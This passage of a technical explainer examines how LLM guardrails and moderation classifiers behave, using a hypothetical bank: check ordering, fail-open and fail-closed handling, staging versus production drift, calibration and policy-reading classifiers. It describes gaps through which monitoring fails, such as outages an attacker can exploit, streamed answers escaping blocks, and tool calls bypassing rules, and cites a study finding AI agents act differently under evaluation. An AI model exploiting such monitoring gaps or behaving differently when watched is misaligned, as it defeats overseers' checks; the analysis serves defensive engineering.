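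This advantage disappears when checks rewrite text. Suppose the bank already blocks any message that contains a full card number and directs the customer to a secure form. It then installs a check that masks card numbers. If the mask runs first, the older check finds no number and lets the message through, so the new check has removed a block. If the older check runs first, or both run at the same time, the older check reads the original number and blocks the message as before.

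In NeMo, the engine affects which of these happens. IORails runs rewriting rails before rails that only judge text, whatever order the developer chose, so the bank's older check would stop matching. If even one rail rewrites text, IORails also runs all its input and output rails one after another, even if the developer set them to run in parallel. LLMRails can run rewriting rails in parallel, but NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that the result may then depend on timing, and recommends sequential mode for such cases.

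In Guardrails AI, validators may run in sequence or concurrently. In sequence, the framework applies repairs in the order in which the developer listed the validators. When they run concurrently, Guardrails AI gives some actions priority over others:

1. An exception interrupts the process as soon as its validator fails.
2. If there are no exceptions, the first `filter` or `refrain` to finish determines the result.
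3. Requests to ask the model again come next, and the framework merges them into one.
4. If only repairs remain, the framework merges those.

Which of the two modes an ordinary guard uses depends partly on an environment setting and partly on whether Python's event loop, which manages concurrent tasks, is free. The same validators can therefore produce different text on two machines, such as a staging server and a production server.

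Re-asking causes a different problem. If the ninth check rejects an answer for mentioning a competitor, the model writes a new one. All nine checks then have to run on the new answer, because the first eight verdicts applied only to the rejected one. The new answer may pass every check, or it may contain investment advice that the first didn't.

A developer can also lose checks by accident. Since version 0.9 of Guardrails AI, a second call to the function that attaches validators replaces the validators from the first call if both calls apply to the same text. A developer who adds the ninth check in a separate call could end up with only that check. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.9.0* shows how to avoid this by listing all the validators in one call or by retrieving the existing list and appending to it.

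### When a check doesn't answer

A check may time out, lose its connection or return something unreadable. The system then has no verdict and must either *fail open*, which lets the text through, or *fail closed*, which blocks it.

According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check can't run because, for example, its settings name a model that doesn't exist, OpenAI's guardrail library by default reports that the check found nothing and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, which could mislead a team that expects "safe" to mean that content is blocked. In the stricter "fail-secure" mode, the library raises an error.

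NeMo doesn't handle errors the same way across all its rails. When a rail raises an error, the IORails engine usually blocks the text and returns an internal-error message, and the LLMRails engine usually returns an internal-error response too. On both engines, some errors go straight to the application, and an integration with an outside provider can have its own rule. NVIDIA therefore recommends testing required controls with timeouts, provider errors, malformed results and missing software.

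Failing closed blocks more messages as the number of checks grows. Suppose each of the bank's eight checks is unavailable for 0.1% of messages, independently of the others. At least one check is then unavailable for about 0.8% of messages (1 − 0.999⁸). If every check fails closed, the bank blocks almost 800 of its 100,000 messages a day for this reason.

Failing open seems less harmful than failing closed on average, but an attacker can exploit it. If each of the 1,000 harmful messages depends on one particular check, about one a day would arrive while that check was down. Outages tend to last for a while, though, so an attacker who notices one can send many messages before it ends. The bank might reasonably let its competitor filter fail open and make its self-harm classifier fail closed.

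### How good are the checks?

The 1% error rate in these calculations is an assumption, because the Hub's catalogue gives each validator a short description and some labels but no error rates. Some descriptions are also wrong. For example, the Hub files Responsiveness Check under factuality but gives it the same description as Politeness Check, that it ensures polite output.

NVIDIA found in its own tests that Llama Guard moderated content significantly better than NeMo's self-check rails, which prompt a general language model to judge the text. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* tells developers to treat the example prompts for those rails as a starting point and to evaluate them further before using them in production. NVIDIA also cautions that no precision, recall or false positive rate holds for every deployment. A validator's score on another company's messages would help the bank somewhat,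 but the bank would still need its own labelled examples.

Installing a check also means running someone else's code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a critical vulnerability in Guardrails AI through version 0.6.7. When a developer installed a validator from the Hub, the installer ran a script named in the package without properly validating it first. Anyone able to publish a malicious package to the Hub could run code on the developer's machine.

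The move to PyPI doesn't remove this kind of risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) records that on May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, of the Guardrails AI framework itself on PyPI. Security researchers identified it within about two hours. A team that automatically installed the newest version during that time could have received it. Pinning an earlier version would have prevented this.

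## Does a fixed taxonomy make staging behave like production?

Suppose the bank tests a new guardrail in staging, and it flags 90% of the harmful test messages and 5% of the harmless ones. To get the same rates in production, the bank has to run the same guardrail there, and customers have to send the same kinds of messages as the testers did, in roughly the same proportions. A fixed taxonomy can only help keep the guardrail the same, because it has no effect on what customers type. The taxonomy is also just one of several parts of the guardrail that have to match.

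### What has to match

For a classifier such as Llama Guard, at least six parts can affect the verdict:

| Part | How staging and production might differ | Does a fixed category list prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model | No |
| Prompt template | A library update rewords the instruction | No |
| Active categories | One system has a category that the other lacks | Yes, unless someone can switch categories off |
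| Threshold | 0.5 in staging, 0.7 in production | No |
| Numerical precision | Staging runs a compressed copy of the model | No |
| Serving software | One system splits or streams text and the other doesn't | No |

Staging and production can share a taxonomy but have different categories turned on. According to *Usage considerations*, Cloudflare's gateway runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with categories S1 to S13 and leaves out S14, Code Interpreter Abuse. A developer who tests a downloaded copy with all 14 categories and then moves to the gateway loses the S14 check. Customers can also set each category to flag, ignore or block, separately for prompts and responses, so they have 26 settings to keep the same in both environments. The gateway uses a different model for prompt injection, another category on its list, so a customer who turns that on depends on two sets of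 weights.

The serving software can matter more than the categories. Suppose the bank's testers request complete answers, while its public chat window streams them. Cloudflare's gateway enforces the bank's settings on complete answers. If an answer is streamed through Cloudflare's REST API, the gateway evaluates it and logs the result, but the customer still receives the whole answer. The gateway's own endpoints hold a streamed answer back, evaluate it and deliver it in one piece. With the REST API, a response blocked in staging could therefore reach a customer in production, even if the model, categories and settings are the same.

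OpenAI has a similar complication. A developer can request moderation scores along with a generated answer, but if the answer streams, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing. By then, an application that shows text as it arrives will already have shown any text it should have blocked.

### When the same message gets a different score

Llama Guard computes its score, the probability of "unsafe", without any random choice. But the score may vary slightly between machines, because computers keep a limited number of digits and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a machine kept four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 would round to 1,001.

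A language model does billions of such operations for each token. Their order can depend on the chip and on how many requests the server processes together, so a quiet staging server might give a message a score of 0.4998 while a busy production server gives it 0.5003. With a threshold of 0.5, the message passes in staging and fails in production. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token, doesn't prevent this, because the rounding changes the probabilities themselves.

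For a classifier with a one-token verdict, only messages that score very close to the threshold can flip this way, and there may not be many of them. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found that guard models of this type tend to be overconfident. For Qwen3Guard, they measured an average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right (the expected calibration error) of 0.138, or almost 14 percentage points. Overconfidence pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which should leave fewer messages near a threshold in the middle.

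Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, has a lower calibration error, 0.088, but its method involves random choices. It hides parts of a message and estimates how well it can reconstruct them, once on the assumption that the message is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe),

and a positive score means "unsafe". The model averages its estimates over several random choices of which words to hide. To get the same score twice, an operator would also have to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates those choices.

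Compression makes a larger change than rounding. Eight billion weights take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A team with a small staging machine might therefore test the compressed copy and run the full model in production. The two copies have the same name and categories, but compression rounds the weights themselves, which can shift the score of any message. The team would need to run both copies on the same messages and count the verdicts that differ.

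### Hosted classifiers that change under the same list

If staging and production call the same hosted classifier, they should match at any given moment. But the bank might test in February and serve customers in March, and the provider can change the model in between. Cloudflare warns that it may update the model behind its gateway. Llama Guard's category codes could stay the same while the verdicts change.

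Such changes can be large, as they were for Perspective, the comment-scoring service that is about to close. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The dataset's makers had scored the text with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues ran the same text through the service in February 2023, the number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. These counts give a 46% drop, although the paper's text says 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

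The shift was largest among the highest scores. The dataset's makers had selected 25,000 full sentences with scores of at least 0.75, but only 5,228 sentences scored that high in 2023. A company that had chosen 0.75 as its blocking threshold in 2020 would have blocked far fewer of the same sentences less than three years later, without changing its settings.

Changes over a few months were smaller but still affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had been running for only about six months and had used Perspective to score text from 37 models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text, the share of toxic output changed for 13 models and 24 models changed rank. One of OpenAI's older models moved from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

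Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the largest differences. Perspective's operators had told users that some model updates might change scores without notice. The researchers recommend that providers give each model a version and that benchmarks keep a control set of texts to rescore whenever they add a model. The bank could likewise keep a few hundred old messages to rescore, and would then notice an update even if the provider didn't announce it.

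Updates can also improve a classifier. OpenAI, for example, has kept retraining the classifier that screens image generation in ChatGPT, using feedback it collected. But a better classifier can still break a threshold that a customer tuned for the previous one. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with the moderation model it released in 2024. The forum announcement *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated, meaning that about 30% of texts with a score of 0.3 should violate the policy. Thresholds should then work about as well with later models.

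Calibration doesn't guarantee that individual verdicts stay the same, though. Suppose 30 of 100 messages are harmful, and a calibrated classifier scores every message 0.3. A newer classifier scores 30 of the messages 0.8, and 24 of those are harmful. It scores the other 70 about 0.09, and six of those are harmful. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated on these messages, but with a threshold of 0.5, the old one flags none of them and the new one flags 30.

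At least one customer had trouble moving to the 2024 model. *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a post by adharbertwork on OpenAI's forum, describes checking a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds. The older model flagged about 10 a day, and the new one flagged about 1,000. Raising the thresholds didn't help enough. This is one developer's account, without labels to show which flags were wrong, and OpenAI had promised stable thresholds only for later model changes. The developer noticed the problem while testing the new model, but a company whose provider made the same switch without notice would have found out from its customers.

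Requesting OpenAI's model by its dated name avoids this risk for as long as the company offers that version, and a downloaded copy of Llama Guard avoids it for as long as the bank keeps the file. In both cases the protection comes from pinning the model version. Perspective's customers still had an attribute called toxicity in 2023, but its scores changed anyway.

### An upgrade that switched on old rules

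With a check registry, upgrading the framework can change behaviour even if nobody edits a check. *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026), a post by the maker of the AISIX gateway, describes such a case. The new version, released on September 4, 2026, is stricter about semantic rules, which compare a message with sample phrases by meaning. It requires a threshold for each list of samples and rejects some settings that earlier versions accepted. Upgrading can also repair rules that the gateway had been skipping, so it starts enforcing them.

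If the bank wrote a rule against investment advice last year but made a mistake in the settings, the gateway may have skipped the rule without anyone noticing, because it caused no complaints. After the upgrade, the assistant starts refusing to discuss gold, and perhaps savings accounts too, although the text of the rule hasn't changed. Upgrading staging first would reveal the problem only if staging contained a copy of the faulty rule. If the rule in staging was configured correctly, it would have blocked these questions before the upgrade too, so the test would show no change.

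These rules also make it easy to adjust a threshold in the wrong direction. AISIX refuses a message that is similar enough to a sample on a deny list. If there is an allow list, it also refuses a message that isn't similar enough to any sample on it. Raising the threshold therefore blocks fewer messages with a deny list and more with an allow list, so a team that raises every threshold to reduce false alarms could end up with more of them.

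AISIX Cloud has a test panel where developers can try a saved rule and see the score, threshold, closest sample and verdict. The panel doesn't run in the gateway that handles customers' messages, so a successful test doesn't prove that the rule is active there. The bank can check that by looking at the requests themselves, because the gateway can record a rule's scores even for messages it allows. *AISIX 1.0.0* recommends starting in monitor mode, in which the rules run on real traffic but don't block anything.

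Some requests also bypass a rule that works in chat. If the bank's assistant starts updating support tickets through MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, rules that the bank attached to a model don't apply to those tool calls. The gateway doesn't inspect uploaded files either. A staging test with only chat messages would miss both gaps.

### The same guardrail on different traffic

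Suppose the bank manages to make staging and production identical, so that every message gets the same verdict in both. Its test set has 10,000 messages, half of them harmful, because a balanced set gives plenty of examples of each kind. In production, the prevalence is still 1%. The guardrail's recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5% in both places:

| | Test set | One day in production |
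|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 5,000 | 99,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 900 |
| False alarms | 250 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |

In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

If the bank relied on the test's 94.7% precision and expected 900 correct flags a day, it would plan for about 950 flags in total. It would get 5,850, most of them false alarms.

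To reach 94.7% precision in production, the guardrail would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of its actual rate. The balanced test set is too small to confirm such a low rate. A guardrail that met the target would raise two or three false alarms on the 5,000 harmless test messages, so a few more or fewer by chance would change the estimate greatly. The bank would need tens of thousands of harmless messages, which are easy for a bank to find.

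Once the bank knows its prevalence, it can correct the precision with the formula. This works only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same in production, and both also depend on the mix of messages. For example, a classifier might catch 98% of blatant requests for help with fraud and 50% of subtle ones. Its recall would be 90% on a test set with five blatant requests for every subtle one, but 74% in production if customers sent equal numbers of each.

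### One classifier, tested offline and online

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. The card separates offline evaluation, on a prepared set of labelled images, from online evaluation, on images that users upload. ROOST, which makes free moderation software, was OpenAI's partner for the launch. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision can be very different on real traffic than on a prepared set.

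Recall varied between groups of images within the same category. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report from the card that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The category's overall recall therefore depends on the mix of images in the test, and a service with a different mix should expect a different figure. ROOST adds that performance was weaker for images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

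For the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user uploads. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. These estimates are consistent, since a tool that finds the same number of abusive images with 52 flags instead of 100 has 100/52, or about 1.9, times the precision.

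Both tools screen the same uploads, so the comparison is fair however common abusive images are. But it can't measure the new classifier's recall, since some abusive images may have passed both tools. An offline test can, because someone has already labelled every image in it, including those the classifier misses.

Three early partners also tested the classifier, and Newsroom America reports a result from each. At fal, an AI media company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. These figures can't be compared, because fal's is a precision at a high threshold, SafetyKit's is a recall on one type of image, and invideo AI's depends partly on its rules for banning users. They also don't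 predict what another company would see.

### How far can a test predict production?

Other teams that build AI products have the same difficulty. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a team can rely on offline tests, which use a fixed set of sample prompts, and skip the live trial that gives the new version to a random group of users. He concludes that this can work, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop being true. He also shows that noise can make an offline test seem less useful than it is. In his example, the test appears to explain 24% of the variation in online results under a naive estimate, but the true figure is 60%.

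Noise is a serious problem for guardrails because harmful messages are rare. If the bank labels a random 1,000 of its production messages, it will find about ten harmful ones. If there are exactly ten and the guardrail's true recall is still 90%, there is a 35% chance it caught all ten and a 7% chance it caught seven or fewer. A bank that measured 70% in production after 90% in staging might conclude that something had broken, even though the guardrail's true recall was the same.

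However, unfamiliar wording can change a guard model's verdict. Lek and colleagues fed guard models a request about credit card details, one token at a time, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" as the prompt grew. In models that read from left to right and predict a single verdict, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the result, and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. A bank's customers mention credit card details often and in many positions in a sentence, so a false positive rate measured on a test set written to one pattern could be quite wrong.

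LLaDA-Guard, which has to account for every word of the message, was less sensitive to position. On seven benchmarks it was not trained on, it had the highest average F1 of the guard models compared. That is better evidence of how it would perform on new prompts than a score on familiar data, but it is still an average over other people's test sets. The published scores for OpenAI's dated moderation model have a similar limit. OpenAI trained and tested the model on both production and public data, but it reports category scores only for public data.

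Language is a simpler case. Cloudflare lists eight languages that its Llama Guard model supports for safety classification, and Polish isn't one of them. If the bank tests in English and then opens its assistant to customers who write in Polish, the English results may not apply, even if the guardrail is the same.

Guardrails can also treat long messages differently from short ones. Cloudflare's gateway divides long prompts and answers into chunks and evaluates each one separately. If one flagged chunk is enough to block a message, false alarms add up across chunks as they do across several checks. With a 5% false positive rate per chunk and independent errors, a harmless ten-chunk document has about a 40% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Splitting may also cause the guardrail to miss a request that is harmful only in combination with something several pages earlier. Staging tests that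 use only one-line questions would show neither effect, even though customers may paste in a whole loan agreement.

Output checks may also differ between staging and production because the model whose text they read may behave differently under test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was supposed to measure changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

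They studied agents, not guardrails, and a bank's support assistant may not show the same gap. If it did, the output check would receive more bad answers in staging than in production, so its precision would look too high, for the same reason as with the balanced test set.

### Pinning one classifier or a whole registry

The bank can pin a downloaded classifier by saving the weights, template, category list and threshold, and by using the same precision and serving software everywhere. A message should then get the same verdict in staging and production, apart from small rounding differences. The bank can pin a registry in the same way. It records the exact versions of the framework and each check in a lock file, which tells the installer what to install, and keeps the settings and the order of checks under version control. *AISIX 1.0.0* recommends pinning the gateway's full version number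 instead of an abbreviated one.

A registry has more parts to pin than a single classifier. Suppose the bank runs nine checks. Three use models and have six parts each. The other six are simple patterns with two parts each, the code and its settings. The framework's version, the order of the checks and the rule for failures bring the total to 33 parts, compared with six for the classifier. If each part has a 0.1% chance of differing unnoticed in any release, the chance of at least one difference is 0.6% for the classifier and 3.2% for the registry.

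These rates are invented, and a lock file narrows the gap between them because it pins all the code at once. They also assume that the bank pins everything. If a provider controls the single classifier's weights and has a 5% chance of changing them before the next release, the chance of a difference rises to 5.5%, which is higher than for the fully pinned registry. But the bank can't completely pin registry checks that rely on outside lookups. If a classifier reads a written policy, the bank also has to pin the policy's exact wording.

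A guardrail with fewer parts is therefore easier to keep the same in staging and production, as the argument for fixed lists holds. This requires pinning every part, and a fixed list of categories pins only one. The argument's mistake is to treat the same verdicts on the same inputs as a guarantee of the same results, which also depend on what customers send.

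## Is a classifier that reads a written policy as predictable as one with trained-in categories?

Suppose the bank replaces its self-harm classifier, topic filter and word list with a classifier that reads a two-page policy alongside each message. The policy is a text file, so the bank can pin its version as easily as it pins code. If staging and production use the same file, weights and settings, their verdicts on the same message can differ only because of run-to-run variation. Edits are harder to control, because tidying up one sentence may change verdicts on messages unrelated to it. Customers of OpenAI's moderation service don't face this risk, because the service has no policy text to edit.

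### How a model learns to follow a policy

Any chat model can read a policy pasted into its prompt. Policy-reading classifiers are trained specifically for this task, to prevent them from getting most labels right while ignoring the policy. Meta faced the same problem with Llama Guard's category list, but these classifiers are trained on much more varied policies than Meta used.

OpenAI first developed its method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and says the training rewarded verdicts that matched the correct judgments of human experts. It then released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of this approach, in two sizes (120b and 20b). A developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and read the reasoning afterwards. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented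 content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. The bank's auditors can therefore treat the reasoning as evidence of why the model blocked a message, but not as proof.

Researchers at the University of Maryland and the American bank Capital One trained DynaGuard on synthetic policies. According to *DynaGuard*, they wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. One rule is "Do not give discounts." They combined the rules into 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules, and had language models write conversations in which a company's chatbot followed or broke the policies.

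GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. A conversation failed if it broke any rule. DynaGuard had to reach the same verdict with the whole policy in its prompt. Human annotators checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. The researchers trained DynaGuard on equal numbers of the labelled conversations and ordinary safety examples, then used reinforcement learning on a smaller sample.

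In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) describe how Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, changed the policies while keeping the content the same. It narrowed and widened rules, added exemptions and wrote new rules, recomputing the label each time. For example, a question about buying gold would be safe under the default rules, unsafe under a new rule against investment advice, and safe again if that rule exempted questions about precious metals. The company also merged, reworded and retitled rules so that the model couldn't rely on a familiar phrase. SingGuard can answer at once, check the policy rule by rule first, or do the slower check only when its first answer is uncertain.

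A more recent model, Shieldstral, came out in August 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question. The bank might ask, "Does this message request investment advice?" A separate instruction field sets the strictness and can define what counts as unsafe, and a third field holds the message. The model computes its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as ShieldGemma does, and writes no reasoning. Each question needs its own run.

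Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues report in *Shieldstral* (2026) that they trained their model on about 54.1 million samples. They randomly chose the wording of most instructions and questions from pools of paraphrases, so that the model would tolerate different phrasings. They also paired the same text with different questions, so that a model that answers "yes" to anything harmful would get some of them wrong. For example, a passage that encourages arson might appear once with a question about physical violence, where the answer is "yes", and once with a question about a neighbouring category, where the answer is "no".

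### How accurate are the verdicts?

OpenAI's internal test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model judges the content correctly under every one. The results below, from OpenAI, also include F1 scores on two public datasets:

| Model | Correct on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
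| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

A model can score 46.3% on getting every policy right and still be much more accurate on each one. If it judges each of n policies correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability pⁿ. A score of 46.3% then corresponds to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there are five, and about 93% if there are ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the score can't be converted into an error rate for a single policy.

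Policy training raised the larger model's score by almost 14 percentage points, enough to pass gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking still scored slightly higher. OpenAI still recommends considering a dedicated classifier for complex risks.

DynaBench, the dataset behind DynaGuard, has a separate test set that is closer to the bank's house rules. It contains 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training policies. The researchers planned each conversation around a type of business harm and a way a guardrail might fail. Some policies ban language that ordinary safety lists allow, and others permit things those lists might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. A few require counting, such as transferring a customer only after they have said "representative" four times. The median policy has 10 rules and the longest has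 91.

These F1 scores from *DynaGuard* include each model's average on six standard safety tests:

| Model | Standard safety tests | DynaBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.721 | 0.131 |
| WildGuard | 0.800 | 0.209 |
| NemoGuard, from NVIDIA | 0.723 | 0.237 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.540 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a general model | 0.769 | 0.701 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.811 | 0.731 |

The fixed-category classifiers did far worse than a small general model that simply read the rules. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, though, because the researchers gave Llama Guard 3 the whole policy as a single custom category called "Policy Violations", and some of the rules cover things safety classifiers weren't designed to check, such as the number of sentences in a reply. DynaGuard also had the advantage of training data from the same project as the test.

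In a smaller experiment that helps to explain the gap, the researchers trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-4B, on different data. Training on ordinary safety data alone raised its F1 on DynaBench only from 0.267 to 0.333, while training on the synthetic policies alone raised it to 0.754. The synthetic policies also raised its score on WildGuard's safety test from 0.410 to 0.680, although they contained no list of safety categories. Safety data raised that score further, to 0.796. A model therefore learns to follow policies mainly from varied policies, but it still benefits from examples of the harms themselves.

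Following a policy is hardest when it forbids something normally harmless. *SingGuard* reports accuracy for four cases, according to whether the content is safe under the usual rules and under the rules in the prompt:

| Usual rules → rules in the prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
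| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

SingGuard did better than the general model only on content that it should flag, and slightly worse in both cases where the right answer was "safe". The bank's ban on investment advice belongs in the last case, because a question about gold is harmless until the bank forbids it. If SingGuard did no better on the bank's messages than on this test, it would miss 43 of every 100 such questions.

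Shieldstral's results seem much better. On Mistral's test of adaptability to new categories, it had an F1 of 0.913, compared with 0.941 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is several times larger and reasons before it answers. On standard text-safety tests, both averaged 0.849. But Mistral's new categories are all kinds of harm, such as doxxing and property crime, and 10 of the 12 broad groups have a loose counterpart in the training data. The test shows that Shieldstral can tell harms apart under unfamiliar names, but it is weaker evidence that the model can enforce a rule against a harmless topic, such as gold.

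### Does rewording the policy change the verdict?

A model can score well on all these tests and still change its verdicts when someone rephrases a rule. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this with language models that read a written policy and judge records of what AI agents did. They propose three principles for a reliable judge:

- If a rewrite keeps the policy's meaning, the verdict should stay the same.
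- If a rewrite makes the policy stricter or more lenient, verdicts should move in the corresponding direction.
- Any instability should fall on ambiguous cases, where informed people also disagree.

A judge that ignored the policy altogether would satisfy the first principle perfectly, so the second is needed to catch it.

Some of the rewrites that kept the policy's meaning rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive. Others replaced words, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from". The rest moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three annotators all had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and its threshold for risk.

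Some verdicts change even when the policy doesn't, so Weng and colleagues ran the identical prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how often two runs disagreed. They subtract this baseline, which they call jitter:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate between identical runs.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, two identical runs disagreed on 5.0% of cases. After an exception moved to the front, about 14.1% of verdicts changed, so the excess was 9.1%. The table gives the main results. Its last column is the share of all flips that occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning:

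| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exception | Flips from strict to lenient policy | Share of flips on clear cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
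| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Weng and colleagues report 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, but their detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash with rearranged sentences. Gemini also returned many malformed answers after rewrites, and counting those as flips raises its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. Malformed answers matter for a guardrail because each one forces the system to fail open or closed.

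The judges responded properly to a real change of policy. When the policy went from strict to lenient, 515 of the 516 flips across the five models were from "unsafe" to "safe". Even without subtracting jitter, this change flipped roughly four to eight times as many verdicts as an equivalent rewrite did, which doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the smaller judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. They are right, though, that someone who sees one changed verdict can't tell whether the policy's meaning or its phrasing caused it.

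The flips on clear cases are the most worrying. In one example, a judge gave the same verdict on three identical runs, then reversed it when an exception irrelevant to the case moved to the front. Weng and colleagues treat 18% to 43% as an upper bound on the share of flips that occurred on clear cases, because moving an exception might reasonably draw attention to a different obligation. Without the rewrites that moved an exception, the range is 15% to 34%. Most verdicts didn't flip, however. On clear cases, the excess flip rate was 2.7% to 3.7% for three of the smaller judges and 6.5% for Gemini.

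Not every model is sensitive to how a policy is worded. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large model in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after an equivalent rewrite of the policy than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases. But since the rewrite didn't increase the overall rate of changes, most of those were probably run-to-run variation and can't be attributed to the rewording.

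The jitter at temperature zero probably comes from rounding differences, which can change an early word in a model's reasoning and thereby change the rest. This is less likely in a classifier that answers with one token. Weng and colleagues also chose ambiguous cases for half of their sample from one benchmark, although only about 10% of that benchmark is ambiguous. Most messages to a bank are far clearer than those ambiguous cases, so both jitter and excess flips should be lower there.

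These judges are general models that weren't trained specifically as guardrails. Training on reworded policies, as Ant Group and Mistral did, might make a classifier more consistent. Mistral's adaptability test can't confirm this, because it uses one fixed question for each category. The bank would have to test it by rewording its own questions.

### A paraphrase and a swap of letters

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found larger effects with small open models. The benchmark turns seven safety datasets into one task, in which a model chooses (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone. Hu separately tested a paraphrased instruction and a prompt with the letters swapped, so that (B) meant "flag", on four models and three of the datasets.

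Hu mainly measures whether a model makes more false alarms or more misses. The more common error stayed the same after the paraphrase in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Swapping the letters changed it in four combinations, all with Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B, which suggests that these models are biased towards one letter regardless of its meaning.

By that measure the paraphrase seems nearly harmless, but the error rates behind it moved a lot. Each cell gives false alarms first and misses second:

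| Model and dataset | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Letters swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |

(XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ethics asks for moral judgments about everyday actions.)

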